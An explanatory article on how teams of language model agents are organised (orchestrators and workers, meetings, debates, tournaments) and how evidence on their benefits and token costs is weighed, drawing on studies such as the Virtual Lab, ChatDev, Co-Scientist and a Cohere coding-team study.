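# Teams of language model agents: how they are organised and how their capabilities are measured

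## What is a multi-agent scaffold?

A multi-agent scaffold is software that lets several language model agents work together on one task. Some scaffolds give the agents fixed roles in a conversation. In others, one agent assigns the work and collects reports, or agents of equal rank post on a shared forum. All of these scaffolds use the same few parts.

### Models, agents and the software around them

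A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and providers usually charge by the number of input and output tokens. The model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. The model retains nothing between calls, so its input must include any earlier work it needs.

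On its own, a language model only produces text. A program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The AI company Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM means large language model.

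A scaffold is the program around a language model. It supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory kept outside the context window, and the control flow (the rules for what runs when). Some writers call it a "harness".

### One literature search, done twice

Suppose a user wants to know what researchers have found on whether speaking two languages delays dementia. A single agent searches, opens a paper, notes the sample and the result, and searches again with a better term from that paper. Every step goes into the same history, so at the twentieth paper the agent can still draw on the second. But fifty papers may not fit into the context window, and then the scaffold has to drop or summarise something. In the experiments in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the software cut the conversation history when an agent came near its token limit. If the lost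 part showed that two of the papers describe the same patients, the agent will count those patients twice. Reading the papers one after another also takes time.

A team of agents could also work on the dementia question. Anthropic's 2025 account of its Research feature describes a suitable design, in which a lead agent plans the work and delegates to subagents that run in parallel. More generally, the lead agent is called an orchestrator and the subagents are called workers. For the dementia question, the orchestrator might send one worker to studies of hospital records, another to brain imaging and a third to critical reviews. Each worker runs its own loop, fills its own context window and sends back a page of findings. The orchestrator then writes the answer from three pages instead of fifty papers.

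The team has separate contexts, whereas the single agent had one. Its agents need to exchange messages because a worker starts with only its instructions and the orchestrator gets back only the workers' reports. The team also needs a rule for combining the reports into one answer. In this case, the orchestrator writes the synthesis.

Separate contexts let a team handle more material and work faster, but the agents have to share what they know through messages. In the earlier example of duplicated patients, suppose the imaging worker has one of the two papers and the records worker has the other. The orchestrator can then spot the overlap only if both workers' reports happen to mention where the patients came from. Kim and colleagues treat this as a basic trade-off, because a single agent has access to its whole history, while a team has to compress what its members know into messages and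 loses information in the process. Anthropic similarly recommended teams for work that splits into many parallel parts or overflows a single context window, and advised against them where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. In 2025 it thought most coding tasks involved less work that could run in parallel than research did.

### The formal definition

Kim and colleagues, a group from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, write an agent system as

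S = (A, E, C, Ω)

A is the set of agents, which may have only one member. E is the environment they share, such as the websites, files or databases their tools act on. C is the communication topology, a list of pairs showing which agents can send messages to which others. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the agents' outputs become one result, whether an orchestrator can overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the run stops. In the literature search, A is the orchestrator and its three workers, E is the web, and C is the three links between the orchestrator and the workers. Under Ω, the orchestrator splits the question, waits for the reports and writes the synthesis.

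Each agent has four parts of its own: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tool calls it can make, a memory, and a decision function π that maps its history to its next action. The agent loop then looks like this:

action = π(history)

observation = E(action)

new history = history + (action, observation)

The history starts as the task description. The agent chooses an action based on this history, the environment returns an observation, and the software appends both, truncating the history if it exceeds the context window. This update is the same for an agent working alone and for a member of a team, so a team differs from a single agent in C and Ω.

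The paper also distinguishes communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. An orchestrator coordinates by splitting the task and monitoring progress, and it communicates when it exchanges findings with its workers. When agents debate as peers, they use the same messages for both.

### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues change C and Ω to obtain the five arrangements they compare. An iteration in the table is one pass through the agent loop.

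| Arrangement | Who can exchange messages | Where the answer comes from | Settings in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | The one agent | Up to 10 iterations |
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them | 3 agents |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each worker | The orchestrator's synthesis | 1 orchestrator and 3 workers; up to 5 rounds, with 3 iterations per worker in each |
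| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | Consensus after debate | 3 agents; 3 rounds, with 3 iterations in each |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each worker, plus some workers with each other | The orchestrator's synthesis, after exchanges among workers | Centralised rounds with limited peer exchanges |

The four arrangements with several agents differ in whether they have an orchestrator and whether the agents can talk to their peers. The independent arrangement has neither feature, and the hybrid has both. Comparing the four lets the researchers test whether a gain comes from hierarchy, from communication between peers, or just from running more agents.

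The dementia search would go differently under each structure. Independent agents would produce three reports, joined together with their contradictions unresolved. In a decentralised team, a flat group of peers with no manager, the agents would read one another's findings and argue over several rounds about which studies to trust. In a hybrid team, the imaging worker could ask the records worker directly where its patients came from, and they might discover the duplicate before either reported. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a plain-language account of the same project, Kim and Liu (2026) call the centralised form "hub-and-spoke" and the decentralised form a peer-to-peer mesh.

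The independent arrangement counts as a multi-agent system in the paper, but its agents never communicate. If a team means agents that can communicate, this arrangement is a control condition rather than a team. The five labels also leave out other differences between real systems, such as whether the agents have specialised roles and how they store what they learn.

The journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*), keeps the same five arrangements.

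### Why an agent that criticises its own work is not a team

Many scaffolds tell an agent to review its draft before it answers. The transcript can look like teamwork, with an author's paragraph followed by a reviewer's objections and then a revision. Kim and colleagues still count this as a single agent, because one model does all the perceiving, planning and acting in one sequential loop. No message has to pass from one context to another, and the "reviewer" works from a history that already contains the author's reasoning, so whatever misled the author can also mislead the reviewer.

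Suppose the scaffold instead sends only the draft to a second copy of the same model, with its own instructions and an empty history. There are now two agents, because this definition counts separate loops, regardless of how many different models run in them. The second copy may do worse without the first copy's notes, but it may also benefit from not seeing the false starts.

### Test-time compute and the simple alternatives to a team

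Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the current interest in it to o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 after training it to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. Running a team of agents is another way to use test-time compute.

A budget is the limit on what a run may use, measured in tokens, money, agent-hours or elapsed time. Agent-hours and elapsed time differ when agents work in parallel. For example, three agents running for an hour use three agent-hours. A claim that budgets were equal can also be hard to check. Kim and colleagues say that they matched the maximum total number of iterations across arrangements, but this is hard to reconcile with the settings in their appendix, which allow a centralised team up to 45 worker iterations and the single agent ten.

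A verifier is a program or procedure that scores any candidate solution without human judgement, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code. There is no obvious verifier for a question like "what have researchers found about dementia?"

Best-of-N runs N independent attempts and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Majority voting takes the answer that the most attempts agree on. It needs no verifier, but the answers must be ones that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or names. Neither method requires the agents to exchange messages, so both are natural alternatives to a team. The independent arrangement above is weaker than either because its aggregator neither selects an attempt nor counts votes.

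### From distributed artificial intelligence to agents trained together

The idea of dividing a problem among programs is much older than language models. Distributed artificial intelligence emerged as a subfield in 1975, and regular workshops began in the United States in 1978. One branch, distributed problem solving, studied how to break up a problem and combine the partial solutions. The other, multi-agent systems, studied how agents coordinate what they know and do, including agents with goals of their own. The programs mostly exchanged messages in fixed formats. In a typical scheme, one program sent out a request for a job, the programs able to do it replied with bids, and the two sides agreed on a contract.

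Chat models made it possible to replace the fixed formats with ordinary language, and in 2023 several systems did so by giving models roles to play. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) paired an "AI user", which gives instructions, with an "AI assistant", which carries them out. A human supplied a rough idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market, and chose the roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A third agent made the task more specific, and the first two then prompted each other until the AI user declared the task done. In early trials the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back, gave empty replies or fell into endless loops of messages, so the final prompts include orders such as "Never flip roles!"

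The next scaffolds were modelled on software companies. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave agents company roles and had them design, code and test software by talking to each other, while *MetaGPT* (2023) gave a product manager, an architect and an engineer written operating procedures to follow. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced a general toolkit whose agents can send, receive and answer messages. Any of these agents may be backed by a language model, a human or a tool, so *AutoGen* uses "agent" more broadly than the definition above. For group conversations, it offers a manager that picks the next speaker and broadcasts the reply to everyone else.

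The early evidence for these systems did not separate the benefit of having multiple agents from the benefit of using more tokens. Li and colleagues found that both human raters and GPT-4 preferred solutions from their role-playing pairs to single-shot solutions from gpt-3.5-turbo, but a long conversation uses far more tokens than one reply.

In all four systems, people designed the roles and the order of work, and the models had no special training for teamwork. By 2026 that had begun to change. According to Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other and encouragement to reach objectives together. He said earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone and handled messages from peers badly. The newer agents can divide the labour themselves for each task,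 so the model now does part of what Ω describes, which the scaffold's code used to do.

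## How do language model agents hold a meeting, and what does it achieve?

A meeting is a structured conversation among agents, with an agenda, an order of speaking and a recorded outcome. A well-known example is the Virtual Lab, a scaffold from James Zou's group at Stanford University and John Pak's group at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub in San Francisco. Its agents imitate an academic research group. A principal investigator runs the meetings, specialists contribute, and a critic looks for mistakes. Kyle Swanson, a graduate student at Stanford, led the study, which *Nature* published in July 2025.

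### A team meeting, step by step

Before any meeting, a human scientist writes a short definition of the principal investigator agent, giving its title, expertise, goal and role in the project. Freethink's *Inside the “Virtual Lab” where AIs and humans collaborate* reproduces this text for the first project, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The human then describes the research problem and asks the agent to pick three specialists and define them in the same way. For a project on the virus that causes COVID-19, the agent chose an immunologist, a machine learning specialist and a computational biologist. The researchers themselves defined the fifth agent, the Scientific Critic, which is meant to find errors and demand answers that are complete but not overly complex.

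A team meeting then runs as follows:

1. The human writes an agenda and sets the number of rounds. The agenda can include questions that the team must answer and the text of scientific papers.
2. The principal investigator opens with guidance for the specialists.
3. Each specialist responds in turn.
4. The critic comments on the responses.
5. The principal investigator draws the discussion together and asks follow-up questions, which start the next round.
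6. After the last round, the principal investigator writes a summary with a recommendation on the agenda.

The Stanford team usually chose three rounds, and a meeting took about five to ten minutes. The specialists have no vote. The critic can object to a proposal, but the principal investigator writes the recommendation.

### Individual meetings and repeated meetings

In an individual meeting, one agent works on a task, such as writing a piece of code, and the critic can also take part. The agent answers, the critic comments, and the agent revises, then gives its final answer after the last round. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes these meetings differently, as one-on-one conversations between a specialist and the principal investigator. Freethink's version follows a diagram from the researchers' paper.

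The human can also run a meeting several times with the same agenda and agents. The results differ because language models generate text partly at random. The principal investigator then reads all the summaries and merges them into one answer, which can combine good ideas from different runs. Unlike best-of-N and majority voting, this also works for open-ended answers. But the procedure doesn't check whether the principal investigator has kept the best ideas and dropped the bad ones.

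Repeated meetings can run in parallel, so they take little extra time. Zou says the agents have had "hundreds of research discussions" by the time he has had his morning coffee.

### The nanobody project

The first project was a search for proteins that bind to new variants of SARS-CoV-2. Antibodies can stop the virus by attaching to the spike protein on its surface, but variants such as JN.1 and KP.3 have mutations that help them evade several existing antibodies. The Virtual Lab worked with nanobodies, which are small, simple fragments of antibodies.

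In the first meeting, the team recommended modifying existing nanobodies instead of designing new ones, and it named four to start from. It chose the software in a later meeting and used further meetings to write the code to run it. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes the resulting procedure. ESM, a language model for proteins, estimated which mutations were plausible. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the spike protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly the two would bind. A weighted score combined the three results, and the cycle of mutation, modelling and scoring then repeated.

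This produced 92 designs, 23 from each of the four nanobodies, and Pak's laboratory made and tested them. Bacteria produced more than 90% of them as soluble proteins, which suggests that the mutations had not ruined their structure. Two of the designs gained new binding. A mutant of the nanobody Nb21 bound to JN.1 and KP.3 and kept its strong binding to the original Wuhan strain. A mutant of Ty1 bound to JN.1, unlike unmodified Ty1.

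To judge a success rate of two out of 92, about 2%, one would need to know how many binders another method finds with the same software and number of laboratory tests, such as a single GPT-4o agent that writes its own procedure or a random choice among the mutations that ESM rates highly. Binding is only an early step towards a treatment. Kim, Kwon and colleagues note that researchers still have to find out whether the nanobodies neutralise the virus, how they behave in the body and whether they are safe. Stanford's article refers to ideas for "a more effective COVID-19 vaccine", which goes well beyond what the binding tests showed.

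### What the humans did

According to CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, the human researchers' words made up about 1% of all conversations. Zou gives a similar estimate in Stanford's article, but for how often he or his lab members intervene.

The share of words written by humans is a poor measure of their influence, because a short instruction can settle a large question. The humans chose the problem, wrote the agendas and set the number of rounds. They gave the agents tools that the agents had asked for, told them to avoid ideas too expensive to test, and did all the laboratory work. They could also read every transcript and redirect the project.

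Zou told Stanford that the agents preferred nanobodies to antibodies from the beginning, because smaller proteins are easier to model. But Freethink reports that the agents resisted choosing and suggested trying both, until the humans rewrote the prompt to insist on one. Both accounts could be true if the agents leaned towards nanobodies without committing to them, in which case a person still had to notice that the meeting hadn't produced a decision.

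A meeting also can't supply knowledge that none of its members has. The agents chose AlphaFold-Multimer over the newer AlphaFold 3, which was already available, because GPT-4o's training data ended before AlphaFold 3 was released. The critic ran on the same model and had the same gap, so it was unlikely to catch this.

### ChatDev's conversations between two agents

ChatDev, the simulated software company from 2023, has its agents meet only in pairs. Qian and colleagues divide its work into design, coding and testing, and split these phases into five subtasks. For each subtask, the scaffold assigns one agent as the instructor and another as the assistant. For example, a reviewer might tell a programmer to remove an endless loop. The two talk until the assistant marks a reply as the agreed solution. The scaffold also ends the conversation after ten rounds, or when two successive revisions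 leave the code unchanged.

Within a phase, both agents see their whole dialogue so far. When the next phase starts, the scaffold passes on only the solutions from earlier phases, so the tester receives the code without the discussion behind it. This keeps the context short, but the tester may miss the reason for an odd design choice.

The assistant can also briefly reverse roles and ask the instructor for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers a vague instruction. Qian and colleagues call this "communicative dehallucination" because it is meant to stop the assistant from inventing the detail.

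### Debates with and without a judge

Multi-agent debate usually deals with a single question. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a blog post by a software researcher, summarises two designs from 2023. In the design by Du, Li and colleagues, several copies of one model answer the question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and revises its own. The agents have identical prompts and no leader, and the standard version uses three agents and two rounds. The final answer is the one the agents converge on. If they don't converge, the scaffold needs another rule, such as a majority vote.

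Liang and colleagues thought that a model can't correct a wrong answer on its own once it has given it confidently, so they told two debaters to disagree and added a judge that picks a winner or asks for another round. According to Meiklejohn, adding more debaters lowered performance because the arguments filled the context window. When the debaters ran on different models, the judge favoured the debater from its own model family.

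### The tournament in Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Co-Scientist chooses among many research ideas. A scientist states a research goal, a Generation agent proposes hypotheses, and a Reflection agent reviews them. A Ranking agent then runs a tournament of matches between two hypotheses, each ending with a decision about which is better.

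The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard formula, a hypothesis A with rating R_A that meets a hypothesis B with rating R_B has an expected score of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, the new rating of A is

R_A + K × (result − E_A)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one match can move a rating. Co-Scientist gives every new hypothesis a rating of 1200. When two new hypotheses meet, each has an expected score of 0.5, so if K is 32, the winner rises to 1216. With the same K, a hypothesis rated 1200 that beats one rated 1400 gains about 24 points, because the win was less likely.

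Matches take computing time, so the Ranking agent compares top-ranked hypotheses through a debate of several turns and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. It tends to match similar hypotheses, and it gives priority to new and highly ranked ones. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones. These enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a good idea isn't lost if its revision is worse. A Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the software adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

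Gottweis and colleagues describe the debates as simulated, and the Ranking agent produces them from a prompt. The debates seem closer to one agent arguing both sides than to a meeting between agents with separate contexts.

| Design | Who speaks | What each speaker sees | How the decision is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab team meeting | Principal investigator, specialists and critic | The agenda and the discussion so far | The principal investigator decides |
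| ChatDev subtask | An instructor and an assistant | Their dialogue in this phase and the solutions from earlier phases | The two agree, or the scaffold stops them |
| Debate without a judge | Copies of one model | The other copies' answers and reasoning | The copies converge |
| Debate with a judge | Two debaters and a judge | The arguments so far | The judge picks a winner |
| Co-Scientist match | The Ranking agent, which simulates a debate | The two hypotheses | The Ranking agent picks a winner, and Elo turns the results into a ranking |

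### What a meeting costs

Suppose that a meeting has T turns of L tokens each, and that every speaker reads the whole transcript before speaking. The agents write L·T tokens in total. The first speaker has nothing to read, the second reads L tokens, the third reads 2L, and the last reads (T − 1)·L. The total number of tokens read is therefore

L × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = L·T(T − 1)/2

If five agents speak for three rounds and each reads all the earlier turns before speaking, they take 15 turns. At 500 tokens a turn, they write 7,500 tokens and read 52,500. A final summary adds 500 tokens of writing and 7,500 of reading. Without the summary, ten agents take 30 turns over three rounds, writing 15,000 tokens and reading 217,500. Doubling the size of the team doubles the writing but roughly quadruples the reading.

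Each agent also reads the agenda every time it speaks. If the human attaches a 10,000-token paper, 15 turns add 150,000 tokens of reading, almost three times as much as the conversation.

Each turn in a meeting requires reading the whole transcript so far, so total reading grows with the square of the number of turns. Several short meetings therefore require much less reading than one long meeting with the same number of turns. Five parallel runs of the 15-turn meeting, each followed by a summary, make 80 turns and require reading 300,000 tokens. Merging the five summaries adds 2,500. A single 80-turn meeting would require 1,580,000. ChatDev similarly saves tokens by starting each phase without the earlier dialogue. A debate can also limit reading to the previous round. If five agents answer independently and then revise twice, each time reading only the five latest answers, they read 25,000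 tokens in total.

### Does the talking help?

A team that debates a question produces several answers, and several answers can help even if the agents never talk. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three agents is then right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With five agents, the probability rises to 0.837. If three such agents debate and reach 78% accuracy, a simple vote would have done just as well. Voting helps less than this when the agents are copies of one model, since they tend to make the same mistakes. If each agent is wrong more often than right, voting makes the result worse.

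Discussion can correct agents that were wrong, but it can also mislead agents that were right. If 70% of the agents start out right, there are more agents to mislead than to correct, so discussion raises the share of right agents only if a wrong agent is more than 2.3 times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled. For example, if discussion corrects 20% of the wrong agents, it has to mislead fewer than about 9% of the right ones. Agents may also conform to one another, which removes some of the independence that makes voting useful.

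A fair test would count the votes before and after the discussion, and would also let a team that holds no discussion use the same number of tokens on extra attempts. Many published comparisons are weaker. On a set of counter-intuitive arithmetic problems, according to Meiklejohn, GPT-3.5 scored 26% alone and 37% in Liang and colleagues' debate, while GPT-4 alone scored 51%. As in the early tests of role-playing pairs, some of the gain may come from the extra text. Du and colleagues found that results improved with more agents and with more rounds. More agents would also improve a vote held without discussion. The effect of more rounds is better evidence for discussion, because another round adds no independent answers, although it does give each agent more computation.

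#### Flat and hierarchical discussions

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, tested whether the structure of a discussion matters. They used four small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters each) on questions about common sense, strategy, social situations and hate speech. In flat teams of three, five or seven agents, each agent answered independently, read the others' answers, revised over several rounds and then voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave each agent its own instructions, such as to look for counterexamples, and made the final decision, which could overrule the majority. The larger hierarchical teams also had two managers between the leader and the other agents.

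Flat teams scored higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Qwen, for instance, scored 85% in flat teams and 75% in hierarchical teams on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the 16 pairs of scores differ by about 8 points on average, but the researchers report a gain of 5.26 points from their statistical test. When they tested each task separately, the difference was statistically significant only for common sense and strategy.

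The two kinds of team differ in how they reach a final answer as well as in who talks to whom. The flat team votes, while the hierarchical team relies on a single small model, so the vote could explain much of the gap. The hierarchical agents also receive different instructions, and splitting up the work may not help with a short question. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchy might do better on complex tasks with clear parts. Agents in the flat team first answer independently, so counting the votes on those answers, before any agent reads another's, would be a useful control, but the main results don't include it.

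In the same experiments, giving some agents personas with an age, gender, ethnicity and occupation lowered the accuracy of flat teams by 1.35 points on average. Yet GPT-4o, which judged the transcripts, gave flat teams with personas higher marks for understanding, coordination, reasoning and clarity, and was more confident in their final answers. Its marks correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.42), so they may be a poor guide to the quality of a discussion as well as to accuracy.

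#### Removing part of the conversation

Another approach is to remove one part of a system and see what changes. Qian and colleagues did this with ChatDev, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They scored the quality of each program by multiplying three measures: whether the code was free of unfinished placeholders, whether it ran, and how closely its text matched the request. The complete system scored 0.395. Without the assistant's clarifying questions, it scored 0.309, which is some evidence that the questions help. But the questions also give the agents extra rounds to improve the code, so part of the gain may come from more attempts.

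Removing the agents' roles had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.221. But the agents still talked to each other in this version, so the drop reflects the change in their prompts. A programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role included a preference for them and wrote command-line programs without that instruction, which a single agent could also receive.

Qian and colleagues also stopped the process early to see how the score changed with each phase. It was 0.251 after the first version of the code, 0.369 once the agents had filled in the missing parts, 0.372 after review and 0.395 after testing. Most of the improvement therefore came from finishing the code, and the conversation between reviewer and programmer added very little by this measure. In the testing phase, the agents also received error messages from running the program, which a single agent could use as well.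 ChatDev used about 23,000 tokens per program, compared with about 7,000 for the single-agent system GPT-Engineer, which scored 0.142.

Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's debate prompt against a simple request to compare two hypotheses. The debate prompt was better at identifying the stronger of two good hypotheses, and it reduced the Ranking agent's tendency to favour whichever hypothesis came second. This tests fairly directly whether arguing before deciding helps, although a single agent may be doing the arguing.

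The researchers also tested the Meta-review agent, which passes lessons from earlier reviews and debates to the other agents. They measured how well the reviews separated correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent raised the score from 0.521 to 0.597 on their own dataset, but only from 0.629 to 0.634 on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The value of shared feedback seems to depend heavily on the task.

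Gottweis and colleagues used the same GPQA questions to check the tournament itself. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and choosing the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. Their baseline was the average accuracy of 32 responses per question from the underlying model, Gemini 2.0. A majority vote among those 32 responses would be a harder baseline to beat.

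Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 open research problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ordering would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight. In a later laboratory test, three of five drugs inhibited leukaemia cells. Cancer specialists had picked the five from the tournament's 30 top-ranked suggestions, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the ranking.

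The evidence that meetings helped the Virtual Lab is less precise. Zou told Freethink that agents with different expertise did better than a single AI or several general "scientist" agents, and that the critic was especially helpful. Kim, Kwon and colleagues similarly report that groups without specialised roles repeated themselves and often failed to settle on a strategy. Neither account gives figures. Better results from specialised agents than from general ones in a meeting would support the use of roles, but wouldn't show that the specialists have to meet. One could test this by giving each specialist's definition to an agent working alone, with the same tools and number of tokens, and having the principal investigator merge the answers.

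## How do agents divide work and share results outside meetings?

Agents can also work as a team without meeting. Each does its own part and passes on the result in writing, as a report to an orchestrator, a standard document in a common pool, or a post or piece of code that everyone can read. The agents don't all have to read a long conversation, but no agent sees everything the others have seen.

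| Mechanism | What an agent sees | Where information is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | A worker sees its instructions, and the orchestrator sees the workers' reports | In vague instructions and short reports |
| Common message pool | The documents that concern its role | In whatever the document format leaves out |
| Shared forum or code repository | Its own work and whatever it chooses to read | In work that nobody posts and posts that nobody reads |

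### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how an orchestrator and its workers answer a research question:

1. The orchestrator plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context window, because the scaffold cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates workers, typically three to five at once. Each gets a goal, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.
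3. The workers search in parallel. After each search, a worker judges the results and decides what to look for next.
4. The orchestrator reads the workers' reports and either creates more workers or writes the answer.
5. A separate citation agent finds the places in the sources that support the answer's claims.

In an early version, the orchestrator's instructions could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The orchestrator couldn't correct this midway because it waited for the whole batch of workers to finish, and the workers couldn't talk to each other.

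Anthropic made the instructions more detailed and added rules about how many agents and tool calls to use, because early orchestrators sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. Under these rules, a simple factual question gets 1 agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison gets 2 to 4 workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than 10 workers.

The workers' reports also lose information, so Anthropic recommends that workers save long results, such as code or data, as files and send the orchestrator only a reference.

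On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the scores. If the gain is relative, it could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 40% to 76%. Anthropic's example task also suits a team very well, because finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 splits easily into separate searches. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

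Anthropic's figure of about 15 times compares a team's token use with that of an ordinary chat. A single agent already uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent (15/4 = 3.75). This is a rough estimate, because people may give chats, agents and teams different kinds of work.

The extra tokens could explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem.

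#### Why the orchestrator reads only reports

Short reports from workers save money because the orchestrator rereads its whole context at every step. Suppose a worker collects 40,000 tokens of search results, and the orchestrator then takes 30 more steps. Over those steps, the orchestrator would read an extra 1.2 million tokens if the worker passed on all the results, but 30,000 if it sent a 1,000-token report.

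*Delegent* (2026) describes a scaffold built on this idea, with an expensive model as the orchestrator and a cheap one for the workers. The orchestrator receives each worker's final report but not its tool outputs. For searches, the report contains an answer, the evidence for it and the worker's confidence. The orchestrator decides whether to accept the report and can make a few checks of its own.

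### Cohere's study of coding teams

In October 2026, the AI company Cohere published *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a study that changed one part of an orchestrator's team at a time. The study used ProgramBench, a set of 200 programming tasks. In each task, the agents get a program they can run but whose code they can't read, along with its documentation, and they have to write a new program that behaves the same way. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes, averaged over all tasks.

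All the agents work in the same workspace. A worker sees its own assignment but not the full task description or the other workers' conversations. Its final output goes to the orchestrator, which can call the same worker back later with its history intact.

The main experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three related OpenAI models. The researchers first gave the agents minimal instructions, telling the orchestrator little more than to give its workers tasks that didn't conflict. With these instructions, a single agent scored 52.1% and a team scored 61.8%, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. The researchers then told the agents to investigate and plan first, then write the code, then verify it. This raised the single agent's score to 57.7% and the team's to 63.1%.

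The staged instructions improved the single agent by 5.6 points, more than half of the 9.7 points that a team added under minimal instructions. Some of the benefit of a team seems to come from planning before writing code, which a single agent can also do when told to.

The Sol teams cost four to seven times as much as the single agent, according to @IT, while Samway and colleagues put the range at three to seven. They didn't match budgets, so their results don't show how well a single agent would do with a team's budget.

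#### Why it was enough to use workers for planning

The researchers next told the orchestrator to use workers at only one stage and do the rest itself. Using workers only for investigation and planning worked as well as using them throughout, at about half the cost. The table gives @IT's figures for teams whose orchestrator kept working while its workers ran. A single Sol agent scored 57.7% under staged instructions.

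| Team | What the workers do | Score | Cost of all 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol orchestrator and Sol workers | All three stages | 63.2% | $510 |
| Sol orchestrator and Sol workers | Investigation and planning | 63.6% | $249 |
| Sol orchestrator and 16 workers using Luna, a much cheaper model | Investigation and planning | 61.8% | $155 |

This is because, in this task, the agents can't read the original program's code and have to run it with many inputs to find out what it does. Workers can easily divide this up, with one studying the command-line options while another tries unusual inputs. The orchestrator then writes the code with all their findings in one context, and it doesn't have to fit together parts written by different agents.

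The timing of the assignments supports this. Across the 200 tasks, orchestrators that used workers only for planning gave out 674 assignments on average, all before anyone wrote code. Orchestrators that used workers throughout gave out 794 before anyone wrote code and another 830 afterwards, but the later assignments didn't raise the score.

If this explanation is right, planning should matter less when the task already includes a plan. Samway and colleagues tested this with Commit0-Lite, in which agents get the file layout and tests for 16 Python libraries and fill in the missing code. In eight of ten team configurations, workers helped most with writing code. But this is weak evidence, because a single agent already passed every test on 12 of the 16 libraries.

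#### Cheap workers

To compare the value of different teams, the researchers calculated the points gained for each extra dollar:

η = (R_team − R_single) / (C_team − C_single)

When the orchestrator waited for its workers, using Sol workers for planning raised the score by 3.8 points per extra $100 spent. Using Luna workers for planning raised it by 51 points per extra $100, though the Luna team still scored lower than the Sol team. When the orchestrator kept working and chose the number of workers itself, a team with Luna planners scored 60.5%. It achieved 47.5% of the gain made by the Sol team for 13.9% of the Sol team's added cost.

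Having Luna workers write code lowered the team's score below that of Sol alone. The orchestrator has to find and repair the faults in weak code, whereas a weak planner can still correctly report what the program printed.

Scores kept rising as Luna planners were added, from 59.6% with two to 61.8% with sixteen, though each score comes from a single run. Each planner ran the original program about seven times, so larger teams learned more about the program's behaviour. Beyond four workers, adding more to write or verify code didn't help. The extra workers divided the same work into smaller pieces and learned little new.

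#### Reports and messages

The teams in these experiments exchanged information only when a worker received an assignment or finished one. When Samway and colleagues also let agents message each other while they worked, teams using Sol or the mid-range model Terra scored about the same, but all-Luna teams scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. In Sol teams under staged instructions, 84% of the messages went to the orchestrator and only 4% passed between workers. Most were progress reports, which added little because the orchestrator would receive each worker's result anyway.

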